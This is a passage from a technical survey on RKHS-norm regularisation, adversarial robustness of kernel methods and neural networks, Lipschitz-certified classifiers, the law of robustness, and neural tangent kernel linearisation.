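The link between adversarial training and the norm becomes exact if the attacker can move the feature vectors themselves. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved this for support vector machines, which are kernel classifiers trained with the hinge loss and a norm penalty. Suppose an attacker can shift the feature vectors of the training examples by a total distance of c, divided among them in any way. If no function in the RKHS, even with a constant added, classifies every training example correctly, then for every f

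worst-case total loss = ordinary total loss + c‖f‖.

The proof starts from the fact that shifting a feature vector by a distance d lowers its margin by at most d‖f‖. The whole budget c can therefore raise the total loss by at most c‖f‖. Since the classes are not separable, f gets at least one example wrong. The hinge loss of that example rises by as much as its margin falls, so using the whole budget to shift it can raise the total loss by the full c‖f‖.

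The attacker's budget c is shared across all n examples. If the attacker could instead move each example by c, as in ordinary adversarial training, the total movement could reach nc, and the matching penalty could be up to n times as large. Xu and colleagues consider a per-example budget too conservative for disturbances that behave like noise.

When the classes are separable, as they always are under a Gaussian kernel with distinct inputs, c‖f‖ is only an upper bound on how much an attack can increase the loss, and it can be well above the actual increase. Suppose f classifies every example with a margin of at least 1, ‖f‖ = 5 and c = 0.1. An attack can lower a margin by at most 0.5. Doubling f raises the margins to at least 2 and the possible reduction to 1, so no attack can cause any hinge loss, and the same is true of every larger multiple of f. Minimising the worst-case loss therefore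 does not limit the norm, whereas the penalised objective rises as f is scaled up beyond that point. Deep networks usually separate their training data, so this is the relevant case for them.

A model protected against small shifts in feature space is also protected against small changes to its inputs. For any continuous kernel on a bounded set of inputs, a small change to an input moves its feature vector only a small distance, so the feature-space attacker can imitate it. Most shifted feature vectors do not correspond to any input, so a norm penalty also guards against many attacks that no change to an input could produce.

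Xu and colleagues also used robustness to explain generalisation. They treat the test set as a perturbed copy of the training set and pair each test example with a nearby training example that has the same label. As the amount of data grows, the share of test examples that can be paired approaches 100%, which gives a new proof that support vector machines eventually reach the best possible error. However, the proof divides the input space into small cells, and there are more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ of them for 784-pixel images with values from 0 to 1 and a pairing distance of 1. The proof therefore explains what happens as the amount of data goes to infinity, but gives no useful guarantee for image datasets of realistic size.

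Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, extended the idea to regression, where the condition about separability disappears. If an attacker can move each feature vector by up to δ, the worst squared error on an example is

(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)².

The attacker can change the output by up to δ‖f‖ in either direction and picks the direction that increases the error. With an error of 0.5, a norm of 10 and δ = 0.1, the squared error rises from 0.25 to 2.25. If the feature map does not expand distances, this worst case also bounds the squared error after any change of length δ to the input.

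Ribeiro and colleagues minimise the average of these worst-case errors by repeatedly solving kernel ridge regression, the standard method that minimises squared error plus λ‖f‖². After each solution, the algorithm gives example i the weight 1 + δ‖f‖/|eᵢ|, where eᵢ is its current error, and sets

λ = δ² + δ · (average |eᵢ|)/‖f‖.

Noisier data leave larger errors, which automatically increase λ. This is useful because the best λ in ordinary kernel ridge regression depends on the ratio of the noise level σ to the norm R of the true function, and both are usually unknown. With δ proportional to 1/√n, the new method's error at the training inputs is at most of order σR/√n. Ridge regression with λ chosen without knowing σ/R has a bound of order (σ² + R²)/√n. For σ = 0.1 and R = 10, σR is 1 and σ² + R² is about 100.

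On Abalone, a small regression dataset, the default version explained 57% of the variance in the test data, the same as ridge regression with a cross-validated λ. When an attacker could move each input by 0.1, the default version explained 39% and ridge regression 26%. Training directly against input perturbations gave 27%, which Ribeiro and colleagues tentatively attribute to a harder optimisation problem. Raising δ to 0.1 lowered the variance explained on clean data to 38%. These results are for kernel methods, where the norm is computable, and Ribeiro and colleagues leave the extension to wide neural networks for future work.

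### Results on small datasets

Bietti and colleagues tested their penalties on tasks with few training examples, where regularisation should matter most. In the first experiment, they trained two image classifiers, VGG-11 and the residual network ResNet-18, on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. With the full training set and standard augmentation (random crops and horizontal flips), these networks reach 91% and 93% accuracy. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

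| Method | VGG-11, augmented | VGG-11, not augmented | ResNet-18, augmented | ResNet-18, not augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 51.3 | 44.0 | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Spectral-norm projection | 54.1 | 46.7 | 47.1 | 37.3 |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 51.3 | 44.4 | 45.8 | 41.9 |
| Penalty on gradient of loss | 55.2 | 43.9 | 49.3 | 44.7 |
| Adversarial-perturbation penalty | 51.4 | 45.1 | 48.7 | 43.7 |
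| Gradient penalty | 54.8 | 46.4 | 49.0 | 45.0 |
| Gradient penalty and projection | 55.2 | 46.8 | 49.1 | 44.9 |

The gradient penalty beat weight decay by 2.4 to 7.9 percentage points. Bietti and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten new random subsets for each network, with 1,000 and 5,000 examples and with and without augmentation. The gain was statistically significant in all eight settings.

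The case for combining the bounds is weaker. Adding projection to the penalty on the gradient of the network's outputs brought a significant improvement in only two of the eight settings, and adding it to the penalty on the gradient of the loss did so in four. Penalising the gradient of the outputs was significantly better than penalising the gradient of the loss in all four settings without augmentation, but the loss penalty was better in three of the four with augmentation, perhaps because it weakens on easy examples and so suits an easier task.

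Bietti and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty using 10,000 labelled validation images, ten times as many as they trained on. Anyone who had those images would do better to train on most of them, since VGG-11 with weight decay and augmentation reaches 73% accuracy with 5,000 training images. There were still gains with a validation set of 1,000 images, where the combined method on augmented data scored 55.2% with VGG-11, against 51.0% for weight decay.

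The networks also had no batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales each channel to a fixed spread over the mini-batch. This rescaling would cancel any change in the scale of a layer's weights, so a limit on their spectral norm would be meaningless. It is unclear from these experiments whether the gains would carry over to networks with batch normalisation or to large datasets.

The second experiment used 300 or 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and a five-layer network with average pooling, which is closer to the design in Bietti and Mairal's theory. The Infinite MNIST dataset supplied deformed copies of the digits, used either as extra training examples or for the deformation penalty.

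| Method | Accuracy with 300 digits (%) | Accuracy with 1,000 digits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 89.3 | 94.1 |
| Weight decay, training on deformed digits | 92.4 | 95.6 |
| Spectral-norm projection | 90.7 | 95.0 |
| Adversarial-perturbation penalty | 94.2 | 97.0 |
| Deformation penalty | 94.4 | 97.1 |
| Both penalties | 95.2 | 97.7 |
| Both penalties and projection, training on deformed digits | 95.4 | 97.8 |

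With 300 training digits, the two penalties together cut the error rate from 10.7% to 4.8%. The adversarial-perturbation penalty uses no deformed digits, yet it beat weight decay combined with training on deformed digits. Using both penalties was significantly better than using either alone, as the theory predicts if searching over more kinds of u gives a tighter lower bound. But the deformation penalty also gives the network information about which changes to an image are harmless, and this could help whether or not the RKHS norm matters.

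In the third experiment, Bietti and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to recognise whether a protein belongs to a given superfamily, a group of distantly related proteins. They used 102 such tasks, each with 100 training sequences. They chose the settings on the first 51 tasks and reported the average score on the other 51. The score, auROC50, is the area under the ROC curve up to 50% false positives, and it measures how well the network ranks true members above other proteins.

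Without augmentation, weight decay scored 0.432, PGD 0.488, the adversarial-perturbation penalty 0.577 and projection 0.583. The penalty and projection together scored 0.631, significantly better than the penalty alone. Augmenting the data by randomly changing a tenth of the amino acids raised the score for weight decay to 0.544 and for the combination to 0.639. The combination without augmentation still scored higher than weight decay with it. However, some test sequences may also have appeared in the tasks used to choose the settings, possibly with different labels.

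On protein sequences, penalties based on perturbations worked better than those based on gradients, though the opposite was usually true on CIFAR-10. Each sequence is encoded as a grid of zeros and ones. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the gradient penalty flattens the function only at these isolated points, while perturbations cover the space between them.

The three experiments show that penalties derived from the RKHS norm can help a lot when data are scarce. They provide less evidence about the norm itself. Gradient penalties and spectral-norm constraints both existed before this theory, and a smaller Lipschitz constant could explain much of the improvement without reference to a kernel.

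### Penalising the L² norm instead

The L² norm is easier to estimate. Its square is the average of |f(x)|² over the inputs, so the average over a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the square. *Stochastic Function Norm Regularization of Deep Networks* (Rannen Triki and Blaschko, 2016) uses this estimate as a penalty. Each training step computes the loss on a labelled batch and the average squared output on a second, unlabelled batch, then updates the weights using both.

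They trained LeNet on small parts of MNIST and used the remaining images, without labels, for the penalty. With 100 labelled digits, accuracy was 80.5% with the penalty, against 30.3% for weight decay alone. With 600 it was 92.8% against 88.0%, and with 12,000 weight decay was slightly ahead. Part of the gain at 100 digits may reflect a poorly trained baseline, since Bietti and colleagues' network reached 89% with weight decay and 300 digits.

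Rannen Triki and colleagues later argued that controlling the L² norm can also control the RKHS norm under some assumptions. They tested this on photographs of 17 kinds of flower, using a kernel classifier for which both norms can be computed, and the two penalties gave similar accuracy. But such a classifier is a sum of finitely many kernel functions. With coefficients α and kernel matrix K, its squared RKHS norm is αᵀKα, and the sum of its squared outputs at the same points is αᵀK²α. The squared RKHS norm is therefore at most the sum of squared outputs divided by the smallest eigenvalue of K. That eigenvalue can be tiny, and the guarantee disappears as the number of functions grows. For example, the sine waves in the first section all have the same L² norm, but their RKHS norms increase without limit.

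The L² penalty pulls outputs towards zero, which makes the network less confident but not necessarily smoother. A classifier that outputs +1 or −1 everywhere has L² norm 1 whether its class boundary is straight or convoluted. Fitting random labels would not raise its L² norm, but would normally raise its RKHS norm a great deal.

The L² penalty can still be useful. Rannen Triki and colleagues found that it beat dropout and batch normalisation on MNIST with 100 examples, and that it helped a network trained on 500 images label street scenes better. Batch normalisation seemed to cancel the penalty's benefit.

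### Function-space penalties in recent work

Recent methods often apply the L² norm to the difference between two networks, an approach that *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018) set out. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) used it to fine-tune CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. Fine-tuning CLIP on one dataset often makes it worse on other kinds of image. At each training step, the method makes randomly altered copies of the images in the batch and penalises the squared difference between the fine-tuned and original models' outputs on those copies. A second penalty keeps the fine-tuned model's predictions for an image and its altered copy close together.

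Yuan and colleagues report that their method improved accuracy on both the fine-tuning data and shifted data, such as sketches, for all four versions of CLIP they tried. Penalties on changes in weights, internal features or class scores helped only some versions. *Fora* (2026) likewise argues that fine-tuning should preserve what a network computes, and protects the directions that a capability uses rather than those in which the weights are large. Both methods limit how far a network moves from a trusted starting point, but neither measures how smooth the network is.

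Some researchers do penalise an RKHS norm, but with a simpler kernel. Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024), in *FSP-Laplace*, let the user choose a kernel that expresses what is known about the target, such as that it is smooth or periodic. At each step they evaluate the network at a set of context points and compute

f(C)ᵀ K(C, C)⁻¹ f(C),

where f(C) lists the network's outputs at those points and K(C, C) is their kernel matrix. (If the user expects a particular function in advance, its values are first subtracted from the outputs.) This is the squared norm of the minimum-norm interpolant through the network's outputs, so it is another lower bound on the network's own norm, and it tightens as the number of points increases. Unlike the gradient bound, it can detect rapid oscillation even when the slopes are small.

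The choice of kernel needs care because a ReLU network with a corner has infinite norm under many smooth kernels, including the Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2. The estimate then grows without limit as points are added around the corner. Cinquin and colleagues report better results on tasks where the kernel captures real prior knowledge and competitive results elsewhere. The open-source package *laplax* (Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) includes the method, which makes it easier to use, though its demonstration is a small network fitted to a noisy sine wave.

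Another option is to build the network from functions whose norms are known. In *Wahkon* (2026), each connection between two units applies its own learned function from an RKHS, and training penalises the sum of these functions' squared norms. This controls the norms of the individual functions but not the norm of the complete network. *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) instead constructs an RKHS from a parametric model and defines regularised norms on that space that can be computed from the model's parameters.

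*On the Interpretability of Regularisation for Neural Networks Through Model Gradient Similarity* (Szolnoky, Andersson and colleagues, 2022) penalises the trace of the network's NTK matrix instead of a norm. This penalty performed well on MNIST with noisy labels. However, the trace depends on the weights as well as on the function they compute. For a·relu(wx) with w and x positive, the trace is (a² + w²)x², so rescaling a and w can change it without changing the function, as with weight decay.

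*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares several spectral-norm constraints in 2,400 training runs, using small image classifiers and transformers trained on Shakespeare. The optimiser Muon gave lower validation loss and lower Lipschitz bounds than the more common AdamW. The constraints resemble the projection of Bietti and colleagues, but they are meant to limit the Lipschitz constant and do not involve an RKHS. None of these recent methods uses the convolutional kernel for which Bietti and colleagues designed their penalties.

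## Evidence on adversarial robustness

The RKHS norm limits how much an attack can change a network's output, so a network with a small norm and large margins must be robust. However, robustness does not imply a small norm. In 2019, Bietti and colleagues proved a robustness guarantee based on the norm and tested experimentally whether robust networks have small norms. Most later work directly controls the Lipschitz constant instead of the RKHS norm.

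### A margin bound for inputs under attack

The margin bound in the section on generalisation limits the error rate on new inputs. Bietti and colleagues extend it to an attacker who can move each new input by any vector of length up to ε. They count an input as an error if any such move makes its margin negative. With high probability over the choice of training set, for every f in the RKHS and every γ > 0,

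error under attack ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ + 2ε‖f‖) + (a term of order ‖f‖√(mean K)/(γ√n)),

ignoring logarithmic factors in the last term. With ε = 0 this is the ordinary bound. An attack leaves the last term alone and raises the required margin by 2ε‖f‖. For a network of norm 20, with γ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the required margin rises from 1 to 5.

The proof uses the fact that the feature map does not expand distances. A function of norm at most λ therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most λ, so the attack lowers any margin by at most λε. This means the error under attack is at most the probability that an unperturbed input has a margin below λε. The rest of the proof follows the ordinary argument, with the ramp-shaped score shifted so that it stays at 1 up to λε and reaches 0 at λε + γ. The shift does not change the ramp's slope, so the last term stays the same.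 The factor of 2 comes from the ordinary bound's grid of limits on the norm, in which each limit is twice the previous one.

The normalised margin is the margin divided by ‖f‖. When n is very large, the last term is negligible even for small γ, and the bound is close to the share of training examples whose normalised margin is below 2ε. The distance between inputs with opposite labels limits how small this share can be. If two such inputs are a distance d apart, their normalised margins add up to at most d, so both can exceed 2ε only if d is greater than 4ε.

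Using the bound as a certificate requires an upper bound on ‖f‖, because both terms grow with the norm. Using a lower bound instead, such as the steepest gradient found in a search, could produce a false guarantee. For kernel methods the norm can be computed, so the certificate is available. For deep networks, the nested upper bound is usually too loose to help. Bietti and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is difficult to approximate, and say that the guarantee is most useful when training controls the upper and lower bounds together. The guarantee also applies to the average error rate, so it cannot show that a particular image is safe.

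### The CIFAR-10 experiment of 2019

Bietti and colleagues trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, with random crops and flips, using the penalties and constraints described in the previous section. They trained each method at several strengths and measured each network's accuracy on clean test images and under a 40-step PGD attack that could move each image by up to a fixed length. Plotting one accuracy against the other gives a curve for each method that shows the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness.

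No method was best in every setting. PGD training and the penalty on the gradient of the loss tended to do best where clean accuracy was high. The gradient penalty was preferable at low strengths, where it approximates adversarial training well, and PGD was preferable at higher strengths. The separate adversarial-perturbation penalty could be more useful against large perturbations.

Limiting the spectral norms of the layers did not produce robust networks on its own. This is a problem for the theory, because its only upper bound on the RKHS norm depends on the spectral norms. Adding the same limits to PGD training did help. Tighter limits reduced clean accuracy, probably because they prevented a good fit, but could improve accuracy under the strongest attack, which had length 1.

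The penalties also gave some protection against attacks that can change every pixel value by a small amount, although the theory does not directly cover them. PGD training against these attacks helped too.

An experiment of this kind can only overestimate robustness, since a better attack might succeed where PGD failed. *LiST* (2026) explains that a network's true accuracy under attack is at least its certified accuracy, the share of images it provably classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, and at most its accuracy against a particular attack. The 2019 curves give only the upper bound.

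### Stable near the data, steep elsewhere

The same experiment tracked the adversarial-perturbation lower bound on the RKHS norm, computed on 1,000 fixed training images, and the product of the layers' spectral norms, which stood in for an upper bound. With most methods, both fell as the regularisation got stronger, but with PGD the product of spectral norms rose while the lower bound fell.

Bietti and colleagues take this as a sign that PGD-trained networks may have large RKHS norms. Adversarial training has to separate a ball around each training example from the balls around examples of other classes, which can require a more complex function than separating the examples themselves.

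This can happen with two points on a line, labelled +1 at 0 and −1 at 1. The straight line through both labels has slope −2. Suppose training requires a margin of at least 1 everywhere within 0.4 of either point. One function that meets this requirement is flat within 0.4 of each point and drops from +1 to −1 between 0.4 and 0.6. An attacker who can move the points by up to 0.4 cannot change its output, but its steepest slope has magnitude 10, compared with 2 for the straight line. A lower bound computed at the two training points would be zero.

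On this reading, adversarial training makes a network stable locally but not globally. Local stability was enough to protect many of the test images, so a small RKHS norm may not be necessary for robustness in practice.

However, the evidence for a large norm is indirect. The product of spectral norms can rise without an increase in the Lipschitz constant or the RKHS norm if layers stretch directions that later layers ignore. The lower bound covered only perturbations of 1,000 training images. A wide gap between the product and the lower bound could mean that the network is steep far from the data, or that both bounds are loose. Searching for steep regions away from the training images would help distinguish these explanations.

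Bietti and colleagues also tested the margin bound qualitatively for the gradient penalty, where the two quantities moved together. They plotted the distribution of normalised margins at several penalty strengths, using the lower bound in place of the norm. In these plots, weak penalties looked better against small attacks and strong penalties looked better against large ones. Accuracy under attack on the test images followed the same pattern. This supports using the bound to choose the penalty strength, but dividing by a lower bound on the norm can overstate the normalised margins, so they don't guarantee robustness.

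### The law of robustness

If global stability is the goal, a natural question is what it costs. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that it costs parameters. Fitting n noisy examples in d dimensions with a model of p parameters requires a Lipschitz constant of order at least

√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. About n parameters are normally enough to fit n labels, but the bound does not come down to a constant until p is around nd.

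The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The parameters are of moderate size (at most polynomial in n and d), and a small change in them changes the function only slightly.
- The inputs, scaled to a length of about 1, satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. Isoperimetry means that every Lipschitz function is nearly constant on most inputs. The probability that a function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its mean by t or more is at most 2exp(−dt²/(2cL²)) for some constant c. Gaussian inputs and uniform inputs on a sphere or cube satisfy this.
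- The labels contain noise of variance σ², and the model fits them with a mean squared error below σ².

The proof is easiest to follow for labels that are random signs. Fix one function f with Lipschitz constant L. Its mean is at least 1 away from at least one of +1 and −1, so by isoperimetry f takes that value with probability of only about exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants. Roughly half the training labels require that value, so the probability that f fits all n labels is about exp(−nd/L²). If we round each parameter to ten digits, a model with p parameters can represent at most 10¹⁰ᵖ functions, and the natural logarithm of this number is about 23p. For any of these functions to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels, nd/L² can't be much larger than p, which gives the law that L must be at least on the order of √(nd/p).

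Suppose n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, the size of CIFAR-10, and the labels are +1 and −1, with 10% of them flipped at random. The noise variance is then σ² = 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. For a perfect fit, the full theorem's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant scales as σ√(nd/p), where p is the number of parameters. This is about 0.6 × 12.4 = 7.4 with a million parameters and 0.74 with 100 million. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they show how the bound scales, not the minimum Lipschitz constant of a particular network.

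Bubeck and Sellke also apply the law to real data, in a discussion they describe as highly speculative. MNIST has 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, and they guess that its effective dimension is only between 15 and 150. This puts nd between roughly one million and ten million. In earlier experiments by other researchers, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, they estimate that robust models need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters.

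The law has limits that affect the case for global smoothness. It applies only to models that fit part of the noise, so it doesn't cover a network that stops training before then. It also assumes isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that for general distributions, on the order of n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that other researchers have extended the law from squared error to a family of losses that includes the common classification losses.

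### A smooth fit with a large RKHS norm

Bubeck and Sellke use a simple construction to show that the law is nearly the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 are almost certainly all more than 1 apart. The construction centers a bump on each training input. Each bump's height equals the input's label at the center and falls linearly to zero at a distance of 1/2. The bumps do not overlap, so their sum fits every label and has a Lipschitz constant of 2. Storing the inputs and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers, about as many parameters as the law requires.

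When K(x, x) = 1, the Rademacher calculation in the section on generalisation implies that any function that fits n random signs has an RKHS norm of at least about √n, however many parameters it has. For 50,000 examples, that is about 224. The norm would therefore guarantee a safe radius of at most about 1/224 for this function at the training inputs, while the true radius is 1/2.

The norm is therefore far too pessimistic as a measure of robustness here, but it is right as a measure of generalisation. The sum of bumps has memorised noise and is zero at nearly every new input. Its norm of 224 makes the margin bound uninformative, as it must be for random labels, while its Lipschitz constant of 2 does not reveal the problem. Functions like this one pose a difficulty for Bietti and Mairal's proposal to use a single number for both stability and generalisation.

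### When a minimum-norm fit is robust

The universal law of robustness states what robustness requires, but not whether training achieves it. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) answers this question for two models that are linear in their trained weights. In both, gradient descent on the squared error finds the weights closest to the starting weights that fit the data exactly. If the model's output is zero at the start, these weights give the minimum-norm interpolant for the model's kernel.

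They measure sensitivity at a new input z, drawn from the same distribution as the training data, as the length of z times the length of the gradient of f at z. With a sensitivity of 5, an attack that moves z by 1% of its length can change the output by about 0.05. They call a model robust if its sensitivity stays bounded as the dimension and the amount of data grow.

The first model, random features, is a two-layer network whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. Bombari and colleagues assume noisy labels and an activation function whose slope, averaged over normally distributed inputs, is not zero, as is the case for tanh and smoothed ReLU. They prove that the sensitivity is then at least of order n^(1/6) for n training samples, however many neurons the network has. The growth is slow, since doubling the bound takes 64 times as much data. Still, the model is not robust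 even at very large widths, where the general law of robustness would allow a robust model.

The proof shows that fitting the noise forces a minimum sensitivity proportional to the noise level. This minimum also depends on a separate factor, the overlap between the gradients of the features at the new input and the features of the training data. A nonzero average slope makes this overlap much larger.

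The second model uses the neural tangent kernel of a two-layer network in which only the first layer is trained. If the activation is even, the sensitivity is at most of order √(nd/p), up to a logarithmic factor. This matches the law of robustness, so the minimum-norm fit is robust once p is sufficiently larger than nd.

In simulations with 1,000-dimensional inputs, the sensitivity of both models kept falling with size when the activation was u² but levelled off when it was tanh. The NTK model's sensitivity levelled off at a value about ten times as high as the other model's. The difference was still visible on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

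Minimising the norm therefore does not by itself make a fit robust. The interpolant has the smallest norm available under its kernel, but that norm can still be large when labels are noisy, and the sensitivity depends on the kernel. The positive result is also narrow. The theorem's network has an even activation and no bias terms, so it gives an input and its negative the same output and cannot represent many functions one might want to learn. The √(nd/p) rate requires the number of neurons to be at least of order n but at most of order d, so it does not cover datasets with far more examples than dimensions, such as CIFAR-10. The rate applies only to typical new inputs, so it does not bound the global Lipschitz constant.

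### Networks with certified Lipschitz constants

A different line of research fixes the Lipschitz constant in advance. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review ten years of this work. Suppose a classifier gives each class a score, and the vector of scores has Lipschitz constant L. No perturbation of an image shorter than

(highest score − second-highest score)/(√2·L)

can change the predicted class. The factor √2 appears because a change in the score vector can raise one score and lower another at the same time. Computing this radius takes a single run of the network.

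In an ordinary network, the Lipschitz constant L is unknown, and the usual bound on it is far too large. Researchers therefore build networks from layers that each have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, often using orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths. They also use loss functions that favor a large margin, the gap between the top two scores. Without a known L, a large margin is little evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image for which an ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of 0.24 for the same image.

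These methods succeed with spectral norms where the 2019 experiment by Bietti and colleagues failed, probably because of two differences. The 2019 experiment limited the norm of each layer's filter matrix, which acts on one patch at a time. Each pixel appears in nine 3-by-3 patches, so the full layer can stretch an image up to three times as much as the matrix stretches a patch. Over the eight convolutional layers of VGG-11, this extra stretching can compound to a factor of up to 6,561. The experiment also combined the spectral-norm limits with a standard loss, which does not penalize margins that are small relative to the Lipschitz constant.

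*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the strongest results of this kind and compares them with those of BRONet, a 2025 network. The tables show the percentage of test images classified correctly, and the percentage both classified correctly and certified at each radius. Some networks were also trained on additional images made by a generative model.

| CIFAR-10 | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
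|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

| ImageNet | Parameters | Generated images | Radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 36/255 | 49.3 | 37.6 |
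| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LipNeXt, trained for the larger radius | 2 billion | No | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Progress on CIFAR-10 is substantial. A well-known 2021 network had 74.6% clean accuracy and certified 61.4% of images at the smallest radius. The best LipNeXt has about the same clean accuracy as the ordinary VGG-11 and ResNet-18 in the 2019 experiments (91% and 93%). But the radii are small. A perturbation of length 36/255 could change one colour value in the image by 36 of its 255 levels, or every value by about two-thirds of a level.

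On ImageNet, LipNeXt still correctly classifies and certifies fewer than a quarter of the images at a radius of 1, although the best earlier network in the comparison reached only 14.2%. At a radius of 36/255, LipNeXt beats the BRONet trained with generated images by only half a percentage point, despite having 23 times as many parameters.

Increasing a network's size can improve its robustness, as the law of robustness would suggest. On 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues made a 32-layer network four times wider, and certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. But the law concerns models that fit noisy labels, and these networks misclassify about half of the test images, so this result does not test the law. With limited training data, a larger network can also be less robust. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, increasing the number of parameters from 64 million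 to 256 million raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%.

The certificates can fail in practice. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found exploitable errors in the code of one widely cited method. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than would be possible if the certificates were correct. A common way to estimate spectral norms approaches the true value from below, which makes the certified radius too large. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that rounding can make a certificate proved for exact arithmetic false for the network as a computer runs it, and gives a method that allows for the rounding error.

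### Global smoothness as a route to robustness

Global smoothness is currently the most successful approach to guaranteeing robustness against perturbations of limited length. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), the two best-performing families are Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers, which also enforces a Lipschitz bound. If p(x) is the share of noisy copies assigned to a class and s is the standard deviation of the noise, applying the inverse of the normal distribution function to p gives a function with Lipschitz constant at most 1/s, whatever the original classifier. The guarantee holds only with high probability, and Hu and colleagues note that certifying one image takes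 thousands to tens of thousands of network runs.

Lipschitz networks lose clean accuracy on ImageNet, even though suitable functions seem to exist. With two classes, a 1-Lipschitz function can classify every training example with a safe radius of ε as long as examples from different classes are at least 2ε apart. At ε = 36/255, this condition fails only for almost identical pairs of ImageNet photographs, which differ on average by less than a fifth of a level per colour value on the 0–255 scale. Brau and colleagues also cite a proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded region. Finding such a function that also generalises seems harder, and more data helps. In one CIFAR-10 study they cite, each doubling of the training set added about 5% certified accuracy.

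Adversarial training performs well in practice, though it offers no guarantees. The best such network that Brau and colleagues cite reaches 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, after training on 300 million generated images. This figure can't be compared with the certified ones above, because that benchmark lets the attacker change every pixel value by a small amount, with no separate limit on the total length of the change. A scaling law fitted in the same work predicts a ceiling of about 90%, at roughly a billion times the computation. If the 2019 measurements also apply here, a network of this kind may be stable mainly near the data.

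The certified networks offer no direct support for the RKHS norm. Their designers set the Lipschitz constant L to 1 and never compute an RKHS norm, which could be large or, for a network with corners, infinite under many smooth kernels. As *LiST* points out, dividing all the scores by a constant also divides L by it, so only the ratio of margin to L matters, just as only the ratio of margin to ‖f‖ matters in the margin bound. When the feature map does not expand distances, ‖f‖ is at least as large as L, so a good bound on L is always at least as useful as the norm for certifying individual predictions.

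Global bounds also don't work for standard transformers, the most widely used architecture, because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Standard attention multiplies parts of the input by one another, so its slope grows without limit as the input gets larger. Researchers have designed Lipschitz versions of attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt avoids the problem by replacing attention with fixed shifts of parts of the image.

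## How gradient descent selects small-norm functions in wide networks

The methods in the last two sections add a penalty or a constraint to training to keep a norm or a Lipschitz constant small. In very wide networks, plain gradient descent can favour functions of small RKHS norm without any added penalty or constraint. This norm is the one defined by the neural tangent kernel (NTK), and a function with a small NTK norm need not have a small norm under the layered convolutional kernel.

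### Linearising the network

Collect all of a network's weights into one vector θ, and let θ₀ be their random initial values. For weights close to θ₀, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

f(x; θ) ≈ f₀(x) + ⟨θ − θ₀, ∇f(x)⟩.

Here f₀ is the function that the untrained network computes, and ∇f(x) lists the derivatives of the output at x with respect to the weights, evaluated at θ₀. The approximation can be highly nonlinear in x, but it is linear in the weights. Apart from the fixed function f₀, it has the form ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩ that defines an RKHS. The gradient ∇f(x) is the feature vector, and the change in the weights, θ − θ₀, takes the place of w. The kernel for these features is the NTK,

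K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩.

For the one-neuron network a·relu(wx) with w, x and x′ positive, the derivatives with respect to a and w are wx and ax, so K(x, x′) = (a² + w²)xx′.

Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, derive how such a model learns. Under gradient descent on the squared error with very small steps, the weights move at the rate Σⱼ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ))∇f(xⱼ). The output at any input x therefore changes at the rate

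Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ)(yⱼ − f(xⱼ)),

so an error on one training example changes the output at x in proportion to the kernel's similarity between the two inputs. If the kernel stays fixed, the equation has an exact solution. After training for a time t,

fₜ(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(I − exp(−tK))(y − y₀),

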